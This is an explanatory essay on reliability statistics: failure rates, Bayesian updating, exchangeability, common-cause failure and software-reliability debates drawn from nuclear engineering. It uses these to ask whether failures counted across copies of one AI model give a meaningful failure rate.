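# Failure Statistics for AI Models: A Population of Copies or One Untested Design

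## How does a count of failed parts become a failure rate?

Reliability engineering studies how often equipment breaks down and why. Its basic quantity is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per unit of use, such as per hour of running. Engineers infer a pump's failure rate from the records of many pumps, because they cannot measure it on just one. For a common type of pump those records are good, since thousands of units run in different plants, each with its own bearings, seals and maintenance history, and some fail every year. By contrast, the developer of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) trains one model, copies it onto many computers, lets it work for a very large number of users at once, and replaces it within months. The copies get an enormous amount of use, but they all share a single design. Whether failures counted across them give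 a failure rate in the engineer's sense depends on the assumptions engineers make when they count pump failures.

### From five failures to a rate

The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the total amount of use during which a failure could have happened and somebody would have recorded it. Suppose a utility runs 100 pumps of one type for 10,000 hours each, and 5 of them fail. The exposure is 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 pump-hours, so the estimated failure rate is five failures per million pump-hours.

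A single pump would need 114 years to accumulate a million hours, while the fleet needs only fourteen months, which is the main advantage of counting over many units. But substituting more pumps for more years is valid only if every pump has the same chance of failure per hour and that chance doesn't change as the pump ages.

Both numbers also depend on definitions. *Component Failure Data Handbook* (Gentillon, 1991) compiles generic failure rates for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The handbook defines a "pump" to include its motor or turbine, control circuits and circuit breaker, so a broken breaker counts as a failed pump. It counts a component as failed only if the component cannot recover without repair. Gentillon left out rates based on summaries of the event reports that nuclear plants file with the NRC, because plants could not be expected to report consistently and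 the exposure, which is needed to calculate a rate, was only roughly estimated.

Even with clean data, five failures do not fix the rate at five per million hours. The same pumps, over another fourteen months, might fail three times or eight. The usual description of this scatter is the Poisson distribution. If failures occur independently of one another at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly n failures in an exposure T is

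P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

If the true rate is five failures per million hours, exactly five failures will occur in about 18% of million-hour periods. True rates of two and ten per million hours would each produce exactly five failures about 4% of the time. A count of five is therefore consistent with a range of rates, and the analyst has to state how wide that range is.

Risk analysts mostly do this with Bayesian statistics. Before looking at the plant's own record, the analyst writes down a probability distribution over the possible values of λ, called the prior. Multiplying it by the Poisson probability of the observed count gives an updated distribution, the posterior. For Poisson counts the convenient prior is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. The Poisson formula contributes a factor λⁿ e^(−λT), the exponents simply add, and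 the posterior is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. Its mean is

(a + n) / (b + T)

The prior behaves like an earlier record of *a* failures in *b* hours, and the update adds the new record to the old one.

Take a prior worth 1 failure in 500,000 hours, which has a mean of two per million. Adding the utility's 5 failures in a million hours gives 6 failures in 1.5 million hours, so the posterior mean is four per million. The central 90% of the posterior runs from 1.7 to 7.0 per million. If the fleet keeps failing at the same observed rate while the exposure grows, the interval closes in:

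| Exposure (pump-hours) | Failures | Posterior mean (per million hours) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | 0 | 2.0 | 0.1 to 6.0 |
| 1 million | 5 | 4.0 | 1.7 to 7.0 |
| 10 million | 50 | 4.9 | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| 100 million | 500 | 5.0 | 4.6 to 5.4 |

The standard deviation of the posterior, as a fraction of its mean, is 1/√(a + n). It is about 41% after the first million hours, 14% after ten million and 4.5% after a hundred million, so ten times the exposure makes the estimate roughly three times as precise. Because relative precision depends on the number of failures, highly reliable equipment takes a very long time to measure well.

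The table also shows that the prior matters less as data accumulate. It lowers the estimate from five to four per million hours in the second row and has almost no effect in the last. A prior based on more data keeps its influence longer. With a prior of 10 failures in 5 million hours, which has the same mean of two per million, the same five observed failures would yield an estimate of only 2.5 per million. When a plant's own record is short, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, and somebody must decide whose record to base it on. Nuclear practice uses records from the rest of the industry. Gentillon offers the handbook's generic rates as a starting distribution for analysts to update with data from their own plant, and *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) gives methods for both the generic and the plant-specific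 estimate.

Standby pumps and relief valves are idle most of the time, so running hours are a poor denominator for their failures. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen occasion when it is called on. Exposure is then measured in demands, the binomial distribution replaces the Poisson, and a beta distribution replaces the gamma. Records are still added together in the same way. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* provides gamma distributions for rates and beta distributions for failures on demand, and the NRC uses them in its standard risk models of U.S. plants.

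### Estimating accidents that have never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of the parts and events that lead to it. The NRC counts its own *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually cited as WASH-1400, as the first full-scope use of the technique. The study team, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had no accidents to count. About 50 commercial plants were operating in the United States, and reactors of the relevant type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The risks therefore had to be "estimated, rather than measured", in the words of the study's executive summary. The team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault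 tree starts from the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the pump failures, valve failures, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. Data did exist for these failures and errors.

Suppose emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails on 1 demand in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the fault tree gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system fails. If a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, the event tree gives a probability of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year that a pipe bursts and cooling is then lost. The study combined many sequences of this kind and arrived at about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years.

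Nobody could check that figure against experience. Even if the true rate had been a hundred times worse, at one melt in 200 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing no melts in 200 reactor-years. The accuracy of the calculation therefore depended on its inputs and its list of accident sequences. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* notes that fault trees, which Bell Labs created in 1962 for the U.S. ballistic missile program, had a large potential for error where data were limited and analysts might miss an unforeseen mishap.

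WASH-1400 put the uncertainty on its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, but critics thought its summary presented them too confidently. According to the agency historian's account in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's treatment of uncertainty. The Commission then disavowed the summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, in 1979, and involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had identified as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. This was good evidence that the trees could find the important paths to an accident, but much weaker evidence for the probabilities calculated from them.

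### What the pump count takes for granted

The most obvious requirement is that the units be similar. Gentillon calls a population of components "homogeneous" when it is reasonable to assume a constant failure rate across it, so that there is no reason to expect the number of failures to depart from the Poisson distribution. Statisticians have a more general notion, exchangeability, which is the judgement that relabelling the units in any order would not change what one expects of them. Real pumps meet the requirement only roughly, so the handbook prints an upper bound beside each generic rate to reflect how much the rate varies across the industry.

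The units must also be used in similar conditions. Two pumps from the same production line can fail at quite different rates if one moves clean water at a steady load and the other moves silty water in bursts. Gentillon separates failures due to wear or apparently random causes inside the component from failures that follow when voltage, pressure, vibration or temperature exceeds the design limits. If a fleet often runs outside those limits, its failure count reflects conditions at the plant at least as much as the pumps themselves.

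The design also has to stay the same while the data build up. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* lists the data periods for successive editions of the industry averages, typically 1998 to 2002 for the original analysis and 1998 to 2010 for the first update. A longer window gives more failures and a narrower interval, but the data are less current. Because the industry had kept improving and plant operators had commented on the use of old data, the laboratory used only the most recent fifteen years for the 2020 update. This compromise works for equipment that changes slowly, because a fifteen-year window still includes plenty of failures and most of the equipment it describes is still in service.

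WASH-1400 limits its own result in the same way. Its summary considers the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were then operating. Multiplying the per-reactor figure by 1,000 would give 1 in 20 per year, but the report rejects this calculation as invalid because it assumes that reactors built over the following 25 years will be the same as those of 1975. The report expected later plants to be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. The objection would hold even without that expectation, because a changed design could also be worse, and the old count cannot show which.

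The Poisson formula also assumes that failures are independent, as does multiplying 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 for the two pumps. When several units fail from one shared cause, such as a bad batch of bearings or a flooded room, engineers call it a common-cause failure. If both cooling pumps had drawn on the same faulty power supply, the estimate of 1 in 10,000 could have been far too low.

### The corresponding terms for AI

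The AI systems discussed here are large neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers, commonly billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. From here on, "model" means one fixed set of trained weights, and "statistical model" means a formula like the Poisson formula above. Copies of a model have identical weights, so they are more alike than any two pumps. They seem to meet the condition of similar units easily, but their failures may not be independent, because a design fault, a defect in the design itself, is present in every copy.

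An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, inputs and tools. One instance may answer a student's chemistry questions while another, with the same weights, edits a company's software and can run commands on its machines. Instances therefore may not meet the condition of similar use. The pump engineer would ask for the operational profile, which is the range of inputs the system meets and how often each occurs, and would want it to be much the same wherever the count is applied.

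Serving means running instances for users. It includes loading the weights onto hardware, grouping requests, choosing each piece of output (often partly at random, by design) and applying any filters around the model. A developer can change parts of this process without retraining the model, for instance by storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Serving therefore affects both whether instances are used in similar ways and whether their design stays the same, and a user may see the same product name before and after a change.

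Retraining is any further training that changes the weights, from a small correction to a long new run. A version is a model as released, until retraining or a successor replaces it. Retraining and replacement cast doubt on the assumption that the design stays unchanged, and they happen on a much shorter timescale than design changes in a power plant. A version in service for six months has only six months to build up a record, however many instances run in parallel.

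Under Gentillon's definition, a failed pump stays failed until somebody repairs it. An AI instance that gives a dangerous answer has not failed in this sense, because it may handle the next request correctly with the same weights. Probability of failure on demand fits better, but somebody has to choose what counts as a demand. It could be a single request, a whole conversation, or a task that takes several hours and involves hundreds of decisions. Each choice gives a very different figure for the same record of incidents.

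## When can different units be counted as one population?

Adding up the records of a hundred pumps makes sense only if each pump's record is evidence about the others. The usual justification is that the analyst judges the pumps exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their labels would not change what the analyst expects of them. The pumps may well differ from one another, as long as the analyst cannot tell, before seeing any failures, which are more likely to fail.

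### Exchangeable units are usually not independent

Let Xᵢ be 1 if unit i fails when called on and 0 if it works. The units are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of the labels and every pattern of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X_σ(1) = x₁, …, X_σ(n) = xₙ)

To count three valves as one population, an analyst must give the same probability to a failure of the first valve alone, of the second alone and of the third alone. The probability of a set of failures can depend only on how many valves failed. An analyst who knows that the third valve has spent thirty years in salt water cannot assign the probabilities this way.

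Independence is a stronger condition. Units are independent if learning what one of them did does not change the probabilities for the rest. Independent units with the same failure probability are always exchangeable, but exchangeable units need not be independent. Suppose a crate of valves came from one of two production lines, and the analyst thinks the two equally likely. Valves from the good line fail on 1% of demands and valves from the bad line on 10%. The analyst has no information that distinguishes one valve in the crate from another, so the valves are exchangeable, and the chance that the first one fails is 5.5%. If it fails, the crate probably came from the bad line, and the chance that the second one fails rises to 9.2%.

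Testing some valves helps the analyst predict how others will perform only because of this dependence. If the analyst were certain that the valves failed independently at 1%, even a hundred failures in a row would not change the forecast for the next valve.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that connects the two ideas. For any unlimited sequence of exchangeable yes/no outcomes, there is a distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that the probability of any particular pattern with k failures among n units is

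P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

The expression inside the integral is the probability of the pattern if the units fail independently, each with probability θ. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ. In the crate example, F puts half its weight on 1% and half on 10%. The value of θ is also the share of units that would fail in the long run.

If an analyst judges the units exchangeable, the theorem lets the analyst treat them as independent draws given one unknown rate. F is then the prior for that rate, and the analyst can update it with a count of failures, as in the Poisson-gamma estimate. The theorem starts from the analyst's judgement and doesn't show that the units are alike.

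The theorem can also fail when the number of units is limited. If a box of ten valves contains exactly one defective valve, the ten are exchangeable, but finding the defective one guarantees that the other nine work. Independent draws from an unknown rate could not give that guarantee. The theorem is still a good approximation when the units at hand are a small part of a large population.

### Ten failures in a thousand demands

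Suppose a utility records 10 failures in 1,000 demands on one type of valve. An analyst who judges the demands exchangeable estimates the probability of failure on demand at 1%. A colleague then sorts the records by manufacturer and finds that manufacturer A's valves failed 0 times in 500 demands and manufacturer B's failed 10 times in 500.

If all the demands were exchangeable, every way of distributing ten failures among the thousand would be equally likely. The probability that all ten would fall on maker B's demands is

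(500/1000) × (499/999) × … × (491/991) ≈ 0.00093

Maker A could equally have had all the failures, so we double this probability to about 1 in 540. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. An analyst who kept the pooled estimate would have to accept that a coincidence this unlikely had occurred.

The analyst judged the units exchangeable before seeing the data, and the total of 10 in 1,000 could not have shown that judgement to be wrong. Only a comparison between groups could have done so, and that required information outside the count. Someone had to think of the right label, in this case the maker's name, and have recorded it.

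Trying many labels makes a misleading split more likely. If the colleague had sorted the valves in twenty unrelated ways, each splitting the demands in half, there would be about a 4% chance that at least one split put all ten failures on one side by luck. The test also assumes that the demands are exchangeable within each maker. If all ten failures came from one badly installed valve, they would all fall under that valve's maker, even if the maker had nothing to do with them.

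A test that finds no difference between two groups can be weak evidence that their failure rates are equal. Had the failures split 3 and 7, the observed rates would have been 0.6% and 1.4%, the second more than double the first. Yet a split at least that uneven happens about a third of the time when the true rates are equal, so the analyst could neither reject pooling nor rely on it.

### Groups with their own rates

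Partial exchangeability is exchangeability within groups but not across them. The analyst would accept swapping the labels of two valves from maker B, but not of a valve from A and a valve from B. If the analyst has no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one maker to be better than another, the makers are exchangeable too, and de Finetti's argument applies at both levels. Valves from one maker behave like independent draws given that maker's rate, and the makers' rates behave like independent draws from a wider distribution.

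This gives the two-level statistical model. For demands, a convenient version is

θⱼ ~ Beta(a, b)
xⱼ | θⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ)

where θⱼ is maker j's probability of failure on demand and xⱼ is its number of failures in nⱼ demands. The beta distribution describes how rates vary between makers. If a and b are known, the estimate for maker j is (a + xⱼ) / (a + b + nⱼ), a compromise between that maker's own record and the average over makers. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage, and it is strongest for makers with short records.

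Suppose a = 1 and b = 99, so that makers' rates average 1% but vary widely. The pooled analysis uses the same beta distribution as the prior for a single rate that all makers share, so the two analyses differ only in what they treat as exchangeable. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | One rate shared by all makers | A separate rate for each maker |
|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 1.0% (0.6 to 1.5%) | 0.17% (0.01 to 0.5%) |
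| Maker B | 1.0% (0.6 to 1.5%) | 1.8% (1.0 to 2.8%) |
| A third maker, no data yet | 1.0% (0.6 to 1.5%) | 1.0% (0.05 to 3.0%) |
| Chance that the third maker has no failures in 500 demands | 1.6% | 17% |
| Chance that it has ten or more | 6% | 16% |

Both analyses give the third maker an average failure rate of 1%. The pooled analysis treats that figure as well established, because it counts a thousand demands on other makers' valves as though they were demands on the third maker's. In the two-level analysis, the third maker could easily turn out as good as A or as bad as B. Analysing each maker separately gives sensible estimates for A and B but no forecast for a new maker.

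The data also favour separate rates. With these distributions, the observed record is about 137 times more probable if each maker has its own rate than if they share one. An analyst who initially thought a shared rate ten times more likely than separate rates should now think separate rates about fourteen times more likely.

The weak point is the assumption that a and b are known, because data from two makers give very little information about how makers in general vary. A distribution with a = 0.3 and b = 29.7 has the same 1% average and fits the two records somewhat better, but it gives the third maker a 42% chance of no failures in 500 demands instead of 17%. Learning how makers vary would require data from more makers, since more demands on A and B would only improve the estimates of those two makers' rates.

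### Variation between plants and makers in nuclear data

Martz and Waller (1978), in *An Exploratory Comparison of Methods for Combining Failure-Rate Data*, set out the same point for reactor components. They were helping an engineering body to combine failure-rate estimates from more than 200 experts and consultants. If λ is a source's true failure rate and λ̂ is the estimate it supplies, the spread among the estimates has two parts:

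Var(λ̂) = E[Var(λ̂ | λ)] + Var(λ)

The first term is the error within each source, which shrinks as analysts collect more data from that source. The second is the real variation between sources, which more data from each source does not reduce. A forecast for a new source must therefore stay wide even when analysts know the old sources' rates perfectly. All the running copies of one AI model count as one source, so running more of them shrinks only the first term.

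Martz and Waller estimate the variation between sources by subtracting the estimated error within sources from the total spread. With few sources the result can be negative, which is impossible for a variance, so they use the total spread instead. They compared thirteen ways of combining estimates on simulated data. Simple averages did well enough with only a few sources, and the more elaborate methods did better with about fifteen or more.

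It is harder to notice that a population is mixed when nobody has sorted it. In *Analysis of Failure Rate Data with Compound Models*, Shultis, Eckhoff and colleagues (1982) worried that analysts who pooled pumps from different manufacturers might be mixing two or more distributions of failure rates. They contrasted a homogeneous model, in which all the pumps share one rate, with a compound model, in which each pump's rate comes from a gamma distribution. They simulated pairs of data sets, each with ten components that ran for 10,000 hours, and used a likelihood-ratio test to judge whether both sets came from the same gamma distribution. The test compares how well one distribution fits all the data with how well two separate distributions fit it.

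The test was not very sensitive. In one typical case the reference group averaged 75 failures per million hours, or seven or eight failures in all. With the best of three methods for estimating the gamma distribution, the second group's average rate had to be about 2.7 times as high before the test detected the difference half the time. With the simplest method it had to be nearly four times as high. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because Shultis and colleagues used a stricter cut-off than the test required. But the best method often produced no usable estimate (in one setting it worked for only 41 of 250 simulated data sets), and they left those data sets out of the calculation. So the failure rates of two makers' pumps could differ by a factor of two or more, and a test of ten pumps from each would often miss it.

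Shultis and colleagues also checked whether assuming a gamma distribution mattered, by generating data from other distributions and analysing them as if they were gamma. The assumption made almost no difference, and the method of estimating the distribution's parameters mattered far more.

Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018) tested these methods on records of real equipment in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They used data from the NRC's operating-experience database on five kinds of component, including motor-driven pumps at 99 plants. They estimated each plant's failure rate from its records for 1998 to 2000 and compared the estimate with its record for 2001 to 2015. A standard test firmly rejected the hypothesis that all plants shared one rate.

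Although the plants had different failure rates, the pooled industry average predicted the next fifteen years with a smaller overall error than the plants' own records did. It was among the three most accurate of the nine methods tried, and its errors were sometimes about half those of estimates based on each plant's own record. This is probably because three years of operation produce very few failures per plant, so a plant's own estimate is mostly noise, while the industry average is slightly wrong for every plant but steady. Two methods that shrank each plant's estimate towards the others did a little better still. A test that rejects equal rates therefore does not by itself rule out pooling, although it is usually read that way. Which estimate to use depends on how large the differences between plants are compared with the noise in each plant's record.

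The improvement was an average over all the plants. For motor-driven pumps, the best shrinkage method gave a worse estimate than the plant's own record at 33 of the 99 plants. The estimate can be much worse at a plant that truly has an unusually high failure rate, because shrinkage pulls it down towards the rest. Gribok and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance which plants will get worse estimates.

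### The reference class problem

An engineer at one of those 99 plants wants the failure rate of that plant's pumps, so an industry average is of little use. The answer depends on which past cases count as relevant. This is the reference class problem, where a reference class is the set of past cases an analyst uses to predict a new one. The logician John Venn described it in the nineteenth century.

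A valve from maker B belongs to many classes, and each can have a different failure frequency. All valves of its type fail on 1% of demands, while maker B's valves fail on 2%. Other classes include valves installed in the same year and valves that carry hot water. Narrower classes resemble the valve more closely but contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the valve itself. Judging a set of units exchangeable amounts to choosing a reference class, so the theorem, which assumes exchangeability, cannot help to choose one.

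Philosophers disagree about whether there is a right answer that the engineer merely doesn't know. The mathematician Richard von Mises defined a probability as the frequency of an outcome over a long sequence of similar cases. Devanesan, in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, gives the example of a doctor who observes a population of men with diabetes and estimates how often they have a heart attack over ten years. Von Mises's theory leaves the probability undefined for any one of those men. Propensity theorists respond by defining probability as the tendency of an individual set-up to produce the outcome, which gives the single case a probability. But anyone who wants to measure it still needs repeated trials of the same set-up, and has to decide which differences between trials matter.

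Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability run into versions of the frequentists' problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. He thinks theories escape it only by becoming too empty to guide reasoning. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The valve has one probability of failing given that it came from maker B and another given that it carries hot water, but no probability of failing apart from any description. Hájek concedes that this leaves the practical problem in place, since the engineer still has to decide which description to act on.

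Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical methods can greatly reduce the difficulty of making predictions about many individuals at once, because a forecaster can check the predictions against outcomes and correct them where they conflict. They argue that these methods cannot solve the problem of finding one individual's probability. In the reactor pump example, there was likewise a clear gain across 99 plants but no guarantee for any one of them.

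### A system with only one example

Some systems are the only ones of their kind, such as the first reactor of a new design or a space probe built for a single mission. Whether such a system has a failure probability at all depends on which events the analyst is asking about.

A strict frequentist will not give a probability that a particular reactor melts down next year, because that year will happen only once. But if a system faces many similar demands, those demands form the long sequence that von Mises required, and a frequentist can speak of the system's probability of failure on demand. This is a fixed but unknown rate. A frequentist can estimate it from the system's record and put a confidence limit on it, but cannot give a probability that it is below a target. Before the first demand there is no record, so analysts usually build an estimate from the system's parts, as WASH-1400 did,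 assuming that the parts behave as they do elsewhere.

To a Bayesian, a probability expresses a degree of belief, so a one-of-a-kind system can have one from the start. But the starting figure depends on the analyst's judgement about which other systems resemble it. Suppose one analyst's prior is equivalent to having seen 1 failure in 100 demands and another's to 1 failure in 10,000, so their estimates start a factor of 100 apart. After 500 demands without a failure, the first analyst estimates a failure probability of 0.17% and the second 0.0095%, still a factor of more than 17 apart.

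For a single system that meets many demands, the two schools nearly agree as the record grows, because both come to rely on the observed frequency. They still disagree about events too rare to appear in that record, and about what to expect from another system of the same general kind. To predict how another system will perform, the two-level model requires an estimate of how much such systems vary. The standard estimate divides by n − 1, where n is the number of systems, so it can't be calculated from one system. An analyst has to estimate the variation from other systems and justify treating them as exchangeable with this one.

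## What do identical copies reveal about a fault in their shared design?

When a bearing wears out in one pump, the other pumps of that type keep running because their bearings wear at different rates. These failures, which engineers call random, come at scattered times, and counting them gives a rough estimate of how soon to expect the next. Suppose instead that the designer chose a seal for every pump that softens above 80 °C. None of the pumps leaks while the water stays cool, but every pump that handles water that is too hot fails. Engineers call this a systematic failure because it comes from a design fault that all the copies share.

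A worn bearing in one pump is weak evidence about the bearings in the others, but a softened seal in one pump shows that every pump of the type has the same weakness, however well the others have run. A clean record is less reassuring for seals than for bearings, because a thousand pumps in cool water would have no seal failures whether or not the seal was sound.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

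A design fault is one source of common-cause failure, in which several units fail through one shared cause. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Schroeder and Smith, 2018) analyses U.S. nuclear records that contain many others. A blown fuse affected two pumps, faulty relays disabled a pair of emergency diesel generators, and grass clogged the racks that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Engineers install a second pump so that the plant can survive the loss of one, but a shared cause can disable both.

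The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that one pump fails on demand, and let β be the fraction of its failures whose cause also disables the other pump. The remaining failures are independent, so the probability of losing both pumps is

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. If β is zero, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the probability that both fail is the sum of an independent part, 0.0009² = 0.00000081, and a shared part, 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The pair then fails about once in 10,000 demands, roughly a hundred times as often, and the shared part makes up more than 99% of the probability.

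Adding a third pump hardly helps. If failures were independent, it would cut the probability that all the pumps fail to one in a billion. But in this model a shared cause is assumed to disable every pump, so the probability stays at about one in 10,000.

A tenth is a round number for illustration. For 1997 to 2015, Ma and colleagues counted 268 common-cause events and about 7,500 independent failures, and they estimated that about 2% of failure events in a pair of units disable both. Each of those events counts as two unit failures, while an independent failure counts as one, so β is about 4%. The two pumps would then fail together about once in 25,000 demands, which is still forty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In groups of four, only about 0.25% of failure events disabled all four units, so the beta-factor model is too pessimistic for larger groups. These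 estimates also depend on judgement, because analysts decide from written event reports whether failures shared a cause.

Two redundant computers that run the same program can protect a system much less than two redundant pumps. Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006), in *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*, point out that if redundant channels of a safety system run the same software, a software failure disables all of them. For software faults, β (the fraction of failures that affect all channels together) is therefore close to 1 whenever the channels receive the same input, and a second channel protects only against hardware failures.

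### How a fixed fault gives a probability

Programs do not wear out. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software has no corrosion, fatigue or fungus, and no variation from one manufactured unit to the next. The computer running a program can break, but engineers count that as a hardware failure. The remaining faults are mistakes people made when they specified, wrote or modified the program, and every copy contains them.

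Chu and colleagues describe how such a mistake lies dormant until a particular combination of inputs and conditions activates it and causes a failure. Testing catches many mistakes, but testers compare the program's results with its requirements, so they will probably miss a mistake in the requirements themselves. They also cannot try every path through a large program.

A program with a fault either fails on a given input or does not, and it will do the same thing next time. Its failures can still be described with probability, because users send inputs in an order that nobody can predict. The time of the next failure is therefore uncertain even though the fault is fixed. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that the word "systematic" has misled people here, because it describes how a fault produces a failure but not when failures occur.

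The argument is easy to write down. Let p(x) be the probability that the next demand brings input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it works. Then

probability of failure on demand = Σ p(x) f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The program determines f(x), which involves no chance at all. All the randomness is in p(x), which is the operational profile.

Suppose a reactor protection program mishandles one rare combination of falling pressure and rising temperature. If that combination makes up 1 in 10,000 demands at one plant and 1 in 100 at another, the copy at the second plant is a hundred times as likely to fail on any given demand, even though the two copies are identical. Littlewood therefore insists that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment, and notes that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than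 at another. He knew of no way to use the usual reliability models to predict a program's failures in one environment from tests in another.

Identical copies are trivially exchangeable, so the harder judgement for an analyst is whether the demands on them are exchangeable too. A count of failures among copies measures how often the trigger occurs where the copies work. A pooled count from the two plants, which face different demands, therefore describes neither of them.

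Running many copies is a very good way to find faults that are rarely triggered. Littlewood reproduces 1984 data on faults in large IBM systems. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running, while the largest, around 1% of the total or fewer, each did so about every 19 months. A single machine would almost certainly never trigger a particular 5,000-year fault, but ten thousand machines accumulate 10,000 years of running every year, so together they would trigger it about twice a year. This works only if the machines do varied work, because ten thousand machines repeating the same calculation on the same data cover no more inputs than one machine does.

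### The dispute over software failure rates

Not everyone accepts that a program has a failure rate. In the 1990s, this mattered to nuclear risk analysts, who had to decide what to enter for a computer in a fault tree. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a report by a committee of the U.S. National Research Council, listed their options. They could estimate a probability from the best available data and random tests. They could assume that the software never fails, or assume that it always fails and design the plant to survive without it. Or they could give up probabilistic analysis altogether, which the committee thought impractical.

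The committee acknowledged that software engineers disagree about whether anyone can accurately assess the probability of software failure, and even about whether software fails randomly. It still agreed that risk assessments should include a probability, so that analysts can see how much software contributes to the risk of the whole plant. Many analysts who distrusted such figures left software out of the fault tree, which amounts to setting its failure probability to zero, and a rough upper bound is better than that. The committee also concluded that assigning a probability to software failure is not substantially different from handling other rare events. One member, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, disagreed with this last conclusion.

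Standards bodies are similarly divided. The aviation standard DO-178C describes how to develop software carefully and warns against converting its assurance levels into failure rates, while the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing.

Daniels and Tudor, who defend the aviation approach, object to treating runs of a program as Bernoulli trials, which are independent trials that each have the same probability of success. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and the counter returns to zero after 65,535. The program could work 65,535 times in a row and then be certain to fail on the next run. Similarly, a program that mishandles 29 February and starts on 1 March 2016 will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent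 to running one copy for a million hours, because the short runs give no confidence that the program will last for two hours.

Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples break the rules of the method. An analyst must first define a trial, with a known starting state, an input and a definite outcome. If the system clears its memory before each trial, as a reactor shutdown device can, the counter cannot carry a value from one trial to the next. In the leap-year example, the date is an input, and no record of past dates covers future ones, so the record did not justify confidence about 29 February.

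Ladkin also thinks that a million copies with one trial each and one copy with a million trials are the same experiment, or nearly so. This seems right for a program that starts afresh on each demand. But Daniels and Tudor describe a program that runs continuously, and a million one-hour runs cannot expose a fault that needs two hours to develop. Ladkin accepts that continuous running needs a different statistical model, so the two sides disagree less here than they appear to.

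More seriously, engineers may not know what the inputs are. Ladkin retells an experiment in which a team jammed satellite navigation signals around a ship in the North Sea, and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer told the team that the radar did not use those signals. The team then asked the makers of the radar's components and found that one small component took its timing from the satellite signals. A tester who left these signals out of the operational profile could have run that radar for years without finding this fault. Ladkin treats this as a practical problem that every evaluation must address, but it also means that the people who compute a failure probability may be wrong about which conditions it covers.

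In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) separate three complaints that they think Daniels and Tudor treat as one. Some analysts misuse the method, as in the leap-year example. Sometimes the Bernoulli assumptions do not fit the system, and other statistical models exist for such cases. And sometimes the assumptions fit but nobody can collect enough evidence, which is a real limit for systems that must almost never fail.

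Their example of success is the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. Real demands on it are rare, perhaps a year apart, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next. The system needed a failure probability no higher than 1 in 1,000 per demand, partly because a simpler hard-wired system backed it up, and statistical testing eventually supported that figure. According to Littlewood's earlier account, the original requirement was 1 in 10,000, but the experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it did not support so strong a claim. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the wider plant and found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

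Daniels and Tudor offer the aviation record as an alternative. They write that in nearly thirty years, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a loose statistical argument, because it uses past aircraft programs as a reference class for the next one without estimating how often the standard's methods succeed.

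Ladkin adds that refusing to use statistics has drawbacks. A colleague's company makes software-based sensors that have run for decades without a software failure, but the developers wrote the software before IEC 61508 existed. Following the standard strictly would mean replacing it with a new program that has no operating record.

The defenders have the stronger argument about whether a failure probability can exist. In both the counter and leap-year examples, it can be well defined if the kind of trial and the profile are stated. The critics are right that people often quote such figures without stating either. The method suits the reactor shutdown computer because that computer has one job, and its engineers have studied the demands on it for decades. The method is much harder to apply to a general-purpose program, because users invent new tasks for it.

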